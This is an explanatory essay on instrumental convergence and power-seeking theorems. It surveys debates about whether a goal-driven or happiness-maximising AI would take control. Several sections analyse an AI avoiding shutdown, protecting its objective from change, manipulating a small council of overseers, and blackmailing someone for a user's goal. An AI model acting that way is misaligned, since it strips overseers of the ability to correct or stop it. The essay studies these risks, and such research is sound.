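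The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that did not share human values. Russell replied that people do this all the time. He thought Facebook's past changes of objective showed how easily companies make such mistakes, while LeCun thought they showed how readily companies correct them. LeCun insisted that threats to humanity's existence "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell countered that nobody designed fossil fuel companies to endanger the climate, but in pursuing profit they outwitted the people who tried to restrain them.

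Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thought the central question in the dispute was whether people could close the gap between their values and the goals they gave machines. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity's existence. If failure meant everyone died, a 0.1% chance of it would mean about 8 million expected deaths.

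Towards the end, LeCun listed what he and Russell might agree on, including that people must be able to update a machine's objective when it causes harm. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful machine with an objective that nobody could change. But if the argument for goal preservation is right, a happiness maximiser would have a reason to make its own objective unchangeable. LeCun's remedy would then work only if engineers could overcome the machine's resistance. He also said that essentially no AI system was autonomous. That was fair in 2019, but language models now run as agents and make their own plans.

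*Fetch The Coffee!*, an essay responding to the debate, makes a stronger argument for LeCun's position than LeCun did. A robot that can carry out a request its programmers never anticipated must work out for itself whose coffee to fetch, how much to fetch, and that it shouldn't go by way of Timbuktu. It would be odd for the robot to get all this right and then conclude that killing someone on the way was acceptable. A machine clever enough to be dangerous might therefore have some safeguards that nobody had to build in.

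This is plausible for a machine whose goal is to do what people mean. It applies less well to a happiness maximiser, whose goal is fixed. Such a machine could understand that its designers also valued self-government and still pursue the goal they gave it.

### Taking control to get things done

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks that even a kind machine would often take control. In September 2026 he described to The Atlantic a hypothetical AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He said a moderately intelligent AI would decide to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide to have a better world to live in.

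An AI that understood what people want could still take control from them. Hinton said that a "very benevolent, superintelligent AI" would push people aside only when its mission required it, but that a lot of the time it would take control "because that's the way to get stuff done". It would do so to pursue subgoals (his word for instrumental goals) that it had worked out itself from the goals people gave it.

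This is a prediction, and it depends on people being slow or unreliable enough to get in the way, which they easily could be. If the town council needs three months to approve a clinic that the machine could open tomorrow, patients suffer for three months longer. If having a say made people happier, the machine might still consult the council, but it would have to judge the extra happiness worth the wait.

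Hinton does not think today's systems are benevolent in this sense, because they mainly pursue whatever goals people give them. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel takes a similar view of the rogue agents of July 2026, calling them amoral rather than evil and "just trying to complete their goals" (quoted in Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). LeCun described the agents' motives similarly but drew the opposite conclusion about how much to worry. Hinton is also less optimistic than LeCun about defence. He points out that a cyberattacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender has to succeed every time, which counts against LeCun's hope that a guardian AI would always win.

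### Does a machine have to think of everything?

Heylighen rejects instrumental convergence because he thinks that no real intelligence could work like the machines in these examples. His reason is that an intelligent system needs values to tell it what is relevant. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities than chess. This is a version of what AI researchers call the frame problem.

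Animals cope with having too many possibilities to consider because evolution has given them many partial and competing values, such as hunger and fear, which direct their attention. Language models cope because they have learned from human text which next steps are plausible. Heylighen argues that a machine that judged everything by a single utility function would have no such filter and would be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities.

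He thinks broad instrumental goals make the problem worse. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, a machine would have to consider an endless list of threats, including hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds and burrowing rodents. It would then have to find a remedy for each and check how the remedies interacted. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites, but metal rusts.

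This is a good argument against a machine that compares every possible plan, but instrumental reasoning doesn't require comparing them all. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s while examining a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. Many relied on rules of thumb, such as counting a queen as worth about nine pawns. A queen's value is purely instrumental, since the rules award nothing for still having one at the end. The programs could therefore pursue something useful without working out every way they might use it.

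Travellers carry some cash because they can't list everything that might go wrong on a journey. Similarly, a spare generator would prepare a machine for hurricanes, lightning and burrowing rodents, even if it hadn't foreseen each of them. The harder it is to foresee particular obstacles, the more sense it makes to hold resources that help with most of them. Heylighen's endless list of obstacles shows that no machine could remove them all, but it also gives a machine a reason to gather power as a precaution.

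His argument about language models is stronger. He says a model planning a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because almost nothing in human writing makes that a plausible step. This seems right about grotesque plans, but many ways of gaining power are ordinary. People go round committees, hide their mistakes and make themselves indispensable, and a model that has learned from their writing could treat such steps as plausible. A sense of what matters to people doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, since con artists use that sense to deceive them.

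Heylighen accepts that a model may take unethical steps towards a harmless goal. For example, an AI trying to save a user's job might look for incriminating evidence to blackmail the user's boss. He expects developers to prevent such obvious wrongs with guardrails, which means teaching the system to reject them. Perhaps they will, but that would be a result of training and would not show that intelligence and values are inseparable.

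He also argues that forcing a model to serve one goal would make it less flexible, less creative and therefore less intelligent. If so, a strict happiness maximiser might lose out to machines with more rounded values. How much this would protect people depends on the size of the handicap, which he does not establish.

### When people are useful, in the way, or neither

A machine with an alien goal might exploit people if it needed them. Bostrom imagines one whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It cooperates with people as long as that yields more digits, and it may even serve them well. It could also take unfair advantage of them, for instance by paying desperate people a pittance to maintain its power stations. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, it would do so at once. The exploitation might be temporary, because better robots would make human labour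 less useful to the machine.

People can also be in the machine's way. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people who can override a machine are a liability whatever its goal, because a machine stopped early achieves less of any goal that takes time. This applies to happiness as much as to pi. But a machine could get rid of one council's veto without ruling the world. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out, in discussing the theorems on power-seeking, that gathering resources disempowers humanity only if the machine gathers enough of them.

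A machine can also harm people because its goal leaves them out, even when they are neither useful to it nor in its way. Muehlhauser quotes Russell's explanation that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often set the others to extreme values. A paperclip machine might cover farmland with factories, though its goal has nothing to do with the farmers.

A happiness maximiser could not ignore people in this way, but it could still use some of them for the benefit of others. Suppose that forcing 100 nurses to work punishing hours would make each nurse lose 50 units of happiness and each of the town's 10,000 other residents gain 1. The nurses would lose 5,000 units in total and the others would gain 10,000, so the machine would force the nurses to work those hours, oppressing them without exploiting them.

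Russell's point also applies to everything people care about besides happiness, such as privacy, truth and self-government. Where these have little effect on how happy people are, the machine may give up a great deal of any of them for a slight gain in happiness.

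## What do the formal results about power-seeking show?

Whether the coffee robot disables its off-switch depends on the numbers. Anyone who claims that power helps with almost any goal has to explain what "almost any" means, and since 2019 several researchers have tried to do this with theorems. The researchers usually assume the machine's goal is unknown, treat it as a random draw from all possible goals, and calculate how often it would give the machine a reason to avoid shutdown or keep its options open.

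### Three rooms and a shutdown

A robot in a hallway can shut down for good, or it can go through a door, pick one of three rooms and stay there forever. If we know nothing about what the robot wants, we can treat every ranking of these four outcomes as equally likely. Each outcome then has the same chance of ranking first, so the robot has a one in four chance of shutting down and a three in four chance of going through the door.

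The robot goes through the door because the state it ranks highest is more likely to be on the other side. If there were 99 rooms, shutdown would be best in only one case out of 100.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a far more general version in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Like Russell's description of the coffee robot, their proof uses a Markov decision process, a model made up of states, actions, probabilities and rewards. A reward function assigns each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives for each step it spends there. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy gets the agent as much reward as possible.

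The model also has a discount rate, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, which sets how much the robot cares about later rewards. A robot with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead, so it compares shutdown with the space just behind the door, ignores the rooms, and is equally likely to prefer either option. The one-in-four result requires γ to be close to 1, so that the robot cares about the distant future almost as much as the next moment. A happiness maximiser would probably have a γ close to 1, because later happiness also counts towards its goal.

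### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they ask how well an agent in a given state would do on average if it received a goal at random:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

In this formula, s is the agent's current state, and V(s, γ) is the total discounted reward it would collect from there by acting optimally. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent is already there and can't affect it. E is the average over possible reward functions. The fraction at the front turns the total into a reward per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

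Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that has shut down is stuck with one random number, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. A robot just behind the door can choose the best of three random numbers, which averages 3/4, so its power is 3/4. In this sense, a robot that goes through the door is seeking power. But the model includes nobody else, so the robot has gained power over its own future and not over any person.

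The measure depends on how likely each goal is. If the robot were certain to want shutdown and nothing else, the formula would assign the most power to shutdown. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by taking any reward function and considering every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose the rewards for the four lasting states are 10, 3, 2 and 1. They can be arranged in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 10 in six of them. Each arrangement counts either for or against going through the door. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever rewards one starts with, at least as many arrangements count for it as against it. "Most" can therefore include an even split.

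Their main theorem is about agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Suppose such an agent can end up in any lasting outcome in two sets, D and D′. A lasting outcome can be a single state, such as being in a particular room, or a loop the agent repeats forever. Suppose also that D contains a copy of D′, meaning that swapping the labels of some states would turn D′ into part of D, and that any other lasting outcomes worth choosing share no states with those in D or D′. Then, for most reward functions, ending up in D is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in D′.

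In the hallway example, D is the three rooms and D′ is shutdown. The proof shows that whenever an arrangement of rewards makes an outcome in D′ the best, swapping the rewards of D′ with those of its copy in D makes an outcome in D the best. So D is favoured by at least as many arrangements as D′, and it can be favoured by more if it has additional outcomes that could be optimal.

A machine that has shut down cannot reach any other state, so if it could have reached at least two other lasting states, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, without its normal scoring. If Pac-Man goes left, he runs into a ghost and the game ends, but if he goes another way, thousands of long-run futures remain possible. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's normal scoring.

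Even in this framework, gaining power is not always worthwhile. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one path leads to three lasting states and another leads to only two of them. The first path gives more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but it is a detour for an agent that wants one of the two states both paths reach. With random rewards, the first path is better only a third of the time.

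Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only optimal behaviour in a finite world that the agent can observe completely, and that real AI systems rarely behave optimally or see everything. They conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. They also say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from others.

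A sequel, Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removes some of these limits by considering a range of decision-makers, from optimal ones to ones that choose at random or learn from experience. The argument depends on someone being able to retarget the decision-maker, for example by changing its reward function so that it aims at different outcomes. If more outcomes lie behind the door, more of the possible targets lie there too.

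Turner has since become much less enthusiastic about the original work. In 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the theorems, saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that the post gave a badly unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal, but in practice rewards shape a system during training, and the system may end up with a different goal or no particular goal.

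### Power as a choice of lotteries

Tarsney uses decision trees, branching diagrams of choices and chance events that end in final outcomes. The agent's utility function scores only the outcomes, so Tarsney avoids assuming that agents add up rewards state by state. Each strategy gives every outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

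He draws the agent's utility function at random to represent ignorance about its goals. The draw must not favour any outcome in advance or rule out any utility function, and with probability 1 it must produce an agent that prefers some outcomes to others. He then asks whether such an agent would choose the more powerful option, without assuming anything else about the draw.

Suppose one option offers every lottery that another offers, plus some extra ones. An agent with random preferences is then more likely to choose the wider option, though it isn't certain to, because the lottery it likes best may be available either way. But if the extra lotteries widen the range in every direction, any agent that cares about the outcome at all will choose the wider option, because it can then make the outcomes it prefers a little more likely. It will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to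 get into this more powerful position. Money, energy and computing power might come close to widening an agent's range in this way, if they improve its chances at whatever it attempts.

Survival fits too, with some idealisation. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, in which the world carries on without it. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, then survival gives it that lottery and usually others. Similarly, an agent that receives free information can always ignore it, so it loses no options.

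Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so Tarsney also compares options after relabelling their outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do. If the first option's range contains a relabelled copy of the second's, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the first option as the second. If the copy lies entirely inside that range without touching its edge, the agent is more likely to choose the first.

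But he proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents tend to choose. For example, suppose an agent can influence four possible outcomes with either a veto or a boost. A veto lets it rule out one outcome, making the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, with the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the expected utility of the veto and the boost for two agents.

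| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please prefers the veto because it wants to prevent the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please prefers the boost because it wants to promote the one good outcome. A random agent's more likely choice depends on how common each kind of agent is. We can't work that out from ignorance alone, so the theory makes no prediction in such cases.

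A happiness maximiser could easily place little value on ordinary good futures. If it thinks some engineered future would contain a thousand times as much happiness as any of them, they all score close to 0 by comparison. It would then give much less weight to preventing one particular disaster than to raising the chance of the engineered future, and people who like their lives as they are might not welcome that.

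The problem of ranking options disappears when one of them offers absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option could be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goal. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, unless the agent would have to give up a great deal to get it or can already expect to do very well without it. For a machine with many strong rivals, trying to gain power would be risky and would often mean giving up something else, so the theory predicts less about it than about a machine that could overpower everyone.

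An agent can gain power in this sense without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and will not give way, one agent's gain in power is at least partly another's loss, but Tarsney leaves the exact conditions for others to work out.

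### Biases that follow from random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from random desires but finds much less convergence. He imagines a superintelligent machine, Sia, and assumes that we have no reason to expect it to like any one possible world more than another. He also assumes that how much Sia likes one world is independent of how much it likes the others. Under these assumptions, if Sia faces a single choice between two acts, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone, it is equally likely to prefer either.

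With three or more acts, or a series of choices, Gallow finds some biases, including one towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a known outcome, and another leads to any of four outcomes with equal probability. The value of the uncertain act is an average of four random numbers. High and low numbers tend to cancel out, so the average is less likely to be very high or very low. The predictable act is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also the worst, but Sia chooses only the best. The effect is modest. In an example with three acts, Gallow puts the chances of Sia choosing each at about 38%, 33% and 29%.

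Sia also tends to make choices that leave it more choices later. Gallow gives an example similar to the hallway, in which Sia can take today's prize and stop, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are five prizes, today's is the best in only one case out of five, so Sia will usually wait.

Gallow agrees with Omohundro and Bostrom that machines will often preserve their desires. Suppose an AI can have prize a or prize b, and changing its desires would make it choose a. The three possible results are then a with the new desires, a with the old desires, and b with the old desires. If each is equally likely to be the AI's favourite, it keeps its old desires in two cases out of three.

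He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. A machine that makes itself cleverer may not know what it will then choose to do, so improving itself can leave more to chance. In his example about survival, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing can therefore lead to many more choices, and a bias towards options that lead to more choices makes Sia more likely to pull the trigger.

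The roulette example shows that wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive, but it depends on an unusual arrangement in which the dangerous option offers more choices. Shutdown normally ends a machine's choices, and then both biases favour avoiding it. Gallow accepts that the two can overlap, and in the hallway example he would agree with Turner and colleagues that a robot with random desires usually goes through the door. But he doubts that a real machine deciding what to do about humanity would be in anything like that position. A world without people might even offer Sia fewer choices, because other decision-makers keep creating new situations to respond to.

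He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. Even if random desires make Sia slightly more likely to eliminate humanity than to take up gardening, both could still be extremely unlikely.

### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the theorems could be correct without showing that AI threatens humanity. Even if power might help a wide range of agents achieve their goals, it does not follow that they would pursue it, let alone so far as to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly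 anyone wants to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail.

Tarsney was replying partly to an earlier version of this criticism, Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He agrees that the existing theorems rest on narrow assumptions about goals and environments, and tries to keep what is right in them. But he doesn't claim that real machines will have random goals, so the later steps in the argument for catastrophe are still unsettled.

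Thorstad objects that a theorem about avoiding shutdown helps explain why a machine that already meant to disempower people would be harder to stop, but not why it would want to disempower them. Turner and colleagues define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, and a machine could seek that in order to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

This is a fair criticism of the step from the theorem to catastrophe. It matters less if the worry is domination, which requires far less than permanently disempowering humanity. A machine that only stops the town council from switching it off has already removed an important check on its power.

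Thorstad next objects that the problem looks too easy to fix. Suppose designers give the robot access to Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that it can move around in freely but never leave. Adding six such states to the hallway example gives ten lasting states: three rooms, shutdown and the six in Dreamland. If every ranking is equally likely, the best state is in Dreamland in six cases out of ten. The same reasoning that implied the robot would usually avoid shutdown now implies that it will usually go to Dreamland and stay there.

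If defenders of the theorem accept this result, they must also accept that designers could make most machines harmless just by adding more sheep. They could instead reply that a sensible machine would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it gives up the counting argument. If six similar states should count as roughly one, we also need to know whether the three rooms are really different before concluding that the robot will avoid shutdown.

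The objection succeeds against arguments that count states, because the number of states depends partly on who builds the model, and a prediction about a real machine should not depend on that choice. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), for instance, represents shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave, whereas Turner and colleagues usually represent it as a single state. But Dreamland would not make a happiness maximiser safe. People are equally happy whichever kind of sheep the machine counts, so adding more of these states would give the machine no more reason to go to Dreamland.

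Finally, Thorstad argues that shuffling an agent's values tells us little about what the agent will do. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and scores the two outcomes 1 and −100. Swapping the scores would make him prefer to rob her. If blackmail and murder were also options, most ways of shuffling the scores would make him prefer a crime. None of this makes him more likely to commit one, because his values did not come from a shuffle. Similarly, a machine that had learned even a rough version of morality might reliably prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity, however many worse options it had.

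### Random goals, trained goals and happiness

Training might leave a machine's goal partly undetermined. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider all the goals consistent with the rewards a machine received in training, and assume that it learns one of them. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the machine is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down.

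Suppose the hallway robot trained in another building and never saw the four lasting states. Its training rewards give no direct information about how it should rank them. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Krakovna and Kramar assume, roughly, that the robot is equally likely to learn each reward function that would have produced the best performance in training. The result again comes from counting. Adding enough lasting states to the new situation makes the chance that the robot prefers shutdown as small as one likes, just as adding rooms reduced it from one in four to one in 100.

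This improves on a completely random goal because it uses what the machine has experienced. But the result depends mostly on the assumption of equal chances, and there's little reason to believe it. Learning systems extend what they have learned to new cases, and some extensions are much more natural than others. If engineers often switched the robot off during training and rewarded it for cooperating, it would probably treat a new switch as it had treated the old ones. If they rewarded it for finishing deliveries no matter what, it might learn to avoid switches everywhere. Both robots could face the same four states, so we can't tell which one we have by counting states.

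The theorems about random goals counter the claim that a machine would need an evolved instinct to avoid being switched off. They show that, in many simple worlds, a patient, optimal agent would choose shutdown only if it had a fairly particular goal. They don't show how likely developers are to produce such a goal, because developers don't choose goals at random.

When a machine's goal is as specific as human happiness, we don't need to count the 24 possible rankings of the four lasting states, because we know which ranking the machine has. Suppose the four states are futures for the town. In three of them the machine stays in service, and people's happiness averages 70, 65 or 60. In the fourth it shuts down, and the average is 50. The machine therefore stays in service. It would shut down only if that led to a higher average than staying, for example because a better replacement would raise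 the average to 80.

Gallow's results apply only loosely to a pure happiness maximiser, for a similar reason. He lets Sia, the AI he imagines, care about how it reaches an outcome, so it might leave people in charge simply because it dislikes taking over. A pure happiness maximiser cannot dislike taking over in itself. It would also follow the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank only where breaking them would make people less happy.

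Tarsney's strongest results apply to a happiness maximiser because they hold for every agent that prefers some outcomes to others and maximises expected utility. Such an AI would widen its range of options in every direction if it could. If it could get absolute power without reducing anyone's happiness, taking it would be at least as good as refusing. Whether it would take control therefore depends mainly on how much happiness would be lost. People might be miserable under a ruler they could not remove, which would count against taking control, but the loss could be very small if they did not notice or mind.

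*The Veto Variable* argues that when only a few people can overrule the machine, even a correct goal of human welfare gives it only a weak reason not to manipulate them. Suppose a council of 10 can overrule the machine in a town of 10,000, and manipulating the council would reduce each member's happiness by 50 units, or 500 in total. If the machine could then carry out a plan that gave every resident just 0.1 units, the town would gain 1,000 units, more than the council lost. In a larger town, an even smaller gain per resident would outweigh the same loss.

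This calculation assumes that happiness adds up across people, that only the overseers lose by the manipulation, and that the machine assigns no value to being corrected. The last assumption matters most. If the machine assigns some probability to being wrong about what makes people happy, or to carrying out its plans badly, losing the council means losing a source of correction. Its mistakes would then affect all 10,000 residents, so this loss, unlike the overseers' loss, grows with the population.

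## What would a machine told to maximise happiness do?

The calculations so far have treated people's happiness as a number the machine already knows. In practice, somebody would have to teach the machine what happiness is. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a way to do this in 2001, and researchers were still arguing about it more than a decade later.

### Machines that love people

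In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted to give intelligent machines emotions, above all an unconditional love for everyone, rather than control them with rules. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are rules of this kind, and the first forbids a robot to harm a human being. Rules are ambiguous, and Hibbard worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them.

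Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what those machines had learned into a much more intelligent machine as its basic values. People's happiness would reinforce whatever the machine had been doing, and their unhappiness would discourage it. The machine would also learn to predict how happy people would be, and it would value that predicted happiness too.

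Hibbard's view of motives was close to LeCun's. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) wrote that people have to live with the competitive motives they evolved but can design the motives of machines. In 2001 he advised against giving a machine any values in its own interest. He would not even make it want human company, in case people wanted to be left alone. A machine built to this plan would not want power for its own sake, so the dispute was about what it would do to make people happy.

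### A galaxy of smiling faces

Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list in 2003 that a machine told to maximise happiness could meet its goal by drugging people or by making huge numbers of microscopic mannequins with happy expressions. By 2006 the example had changed from mannequins to molecule-sized smiley faces covering the galaxy.

He expected the machine to behave well while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it could rearrange matter, it could make tiny objects that its recogniser also counted as smiles. The engineers would never have taught it that these didn't count, because no such objects existed during training. By the time they protested, the frowns of a few billion people would count for very little against trillions of these objects.

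*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates the problem with a story that may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

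Part of the difficulty is that labelled pictures don't determine how to sort an unlabelled one. Suppose only four pictures are possible, showing a smiling woman, a frowning man, a cat and a molecular smiley. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If the engineers label the woman, the man and the cat, two ways remain, and they differ only over the smiley. However many other pictures the engineers label, half of the remaining ways count the smiley as a smile. The numbers are far larger with real pictures, since a black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side can take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ forms.

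This calculation shows that the labelled examples alone cannot determine the machine's answer. The answer also depends on how the system generalises, which may differ from what the engineers had in mind. The calculation does not show that the machine has an even chance of getting the smiley wrong, because, like the theorems that count states, it ignores that some answers are more natural than others to a given learning system.

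Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, found the smiley story absurd because Yudkowsky had imagined a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) also complained that Yudkowsky was attacking an old version of the proposal. He had revised it in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning what happiness is, guided by people's agreement.

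Yudkowsky answered that the machine could easily tell the two apart, but that telling a painting from a person doesn't settle whether the Mona Lisa is smiling. Someone sorting works of art would probably say she is, while someone deciding what a powerful machine should fill the galaxy with would not want to count her. People draw the line according to what they care about, so easily that they don't notice.

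A perfect recogniser of human smiles would not solve the problem either. Yudkowsky thought that a powerful enough machine would wire real faces into permanent smiles and then copy them. He argued that under the 2004 revision, the machine would mass-produce things that resembled programmers agreeing that they saw happiness.

In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) gave a better argument than the one about telling faces apart. He wrote that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world and uses it to predict the long-term effects of its actions. The model would connect human happiness with family, food, freedom, friends and worthwhile work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. A baby starts out valuing warmth and milk and comes to love its mother. Hibbard loved hearing happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to drug her or replace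 her with a doll and a tape recording.

This shows that values can grow well beyond the rewards they started from. But Hibbard cared about his wife, and he could tell from her voice how she was. The machine would start by valuing the voice and would need some reason to start caring about the speaker. Evolution prepared babies' brains for attachment to other people. Knowing that friends make people happy would help the machine predict happy voices, but it could also use that knowledge to find an easier way to produce them.

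### Happy people in jars

Later examples did not depend on the machine mistaking anything for happiness. In a 2013 Q&A about superintelligence, Muehlhauser suggested that the easiest way for a machine to maximise human happiness might be to rewire people's brains so that they were happiest sitting quietly in jars. The psychologist Gary Marcus imagined a machine that put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward.

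In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for a machine satisfying its goal as stated in a way that violates what its programmers intended. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into grins, and one told to make them happy might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

The people in the jars might be very happy, whereas a galaxy of smileys would contain no happiness. If happiness is pleasure, they could have more of it than anyone ever has. If it is life satisfaction, the machine could rewire them to judge that their lives were going superbly. Even if it is getting what one wants, the machine could make them want only to sit in a jar. So a better definition of happiness would not be enough to rule out the jars. Most people would object that they care about other things as well, and that nobody had consulted them.

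Hibbard eventually accepted part of this criticism. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, conceded that his 2001 design might lead a machine to alter people so that they expressed more happiness. His remedy was to let people judge possible futures by the values they have now. The machine would estimate the score between 0 and 1 that each person, as he or she is today, would give to a future F, and take the average:

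value of F = (u₁(F) + u₂(F) + … + uₙ(F)) / n

Here u₁(F) is the first person's score, and n is the number of people. Suppose the residents of a town would give an ordinary prosperous future 0.8 and a future in jars 0.05. After the rewiring they would give the jars 1, but the machine would use their scores from before it. It would compare 0.05 with 0.8 and leave their brains alone.

The remedy removes the reward for making people easier to please. But the machine would then serve today's values for ever, and Hibbard points out that nobody now would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. He would therefore have the machine relearn people's values at regular intervals. These updates would be part of its design, so it would not choose whether they happened. Even so, a machine that foresaw an update might have a reason to keep people's values from changing, because after learning new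 values it would stop pursuing the futures it currently prefers.

The machine would get its scores by questioning detailed simulations of people rather than by holding an actual vote, because there are far too many possible futures for people to look at. Hibbard compares the procedure to democracy and admits that it is very intrusive. The machine might give people roughly what they would have voted for, but it would still dominate them unless they could also overrule it.

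### Could such a powerful machine be so foolish?

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thinks that the machines in these stories could not exist. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) observes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed to make everyone happy by rewiring their brains and putting them in bottles. He finds it odd to call a machine with the same idea superintelligent. He argues that the machine's design would contradict itself, and his argument does not assume that the machine would share human morals.

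The contradiction is in how the machine treats its own mistakes. A highly intelligent machine would know that its abstract concepts are imprecise, that new evidence can overturn its beliefs, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it often has to stop thinking before it has considered everything. Suppose it decides on the dopamine drip, and its engineers tell it that the plan results from a design error. The story works only if the machine ignores them. Loosemore calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and argues that no coherent mind could act as if its reasoning were infallible while knowing it was not.

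Loosemore blames the doctrine on an old picture of AI, in which a machine reasons with logical statements and maximises a number attached to them. He noted that nobody had built a general intelligence that way, whereas about seven billion human brains already worked differently. A brain tries to satisfy many weak constraints at once, so no single inference determines the conclusion. Someone who concludes that keeping people in jars would maximise happiness also knows that people hate confinement, that their own friends would be horrified, and that clever arguments often go wrong. Loosemore predicts that a machine of the logical kind would notice the flaw in its design and rebuild itself to reason more like a brain.

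Engineers could also make the machine check its plans against what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky liked this idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring the programmers. Loosemore asks why a machine that had to consult people before acting would rewire them first. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he accuses Yudkowsky of quietly assuming that efficiency outranks everything else, when designers could easily give it a lower priority.

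Whether he is right about the check depends on how the engineers write it. If the machine must maximise the programmers' satisfaction, it can do so by rewiring them. If it must get their permission before it does anything, rewiring them without permission breaks that condition. Loosemore's version is clearly safer, but it still leaves the machine free to decide how to describe its plans, and people often approve of a bad plan that is described well.

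### Understanding what people meant

The standard reply to Hibbard and Loosemore is that a machine can understand what people meant without being motivated to do it. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, warns against imagining that programmers hand the machine its code and the machine hands the code back if it does the wrong thing. The machine is the code, and has no other values by which to judge it. If a plan seems stupid to the programmers, it is because they are comparing it with what they wanted.

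People are sometimes in a similar position. They know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet they use contraception without feeling they have misunderstood anything. A good tax lawyer knows what Parliament meant a law to achieve and uses that knowledge to get round it. Hibbard's worry about a superintelligent lawyer counts against his own reply to Yudkowsky, because the danger would come from how well such a lawyer understood the rules.

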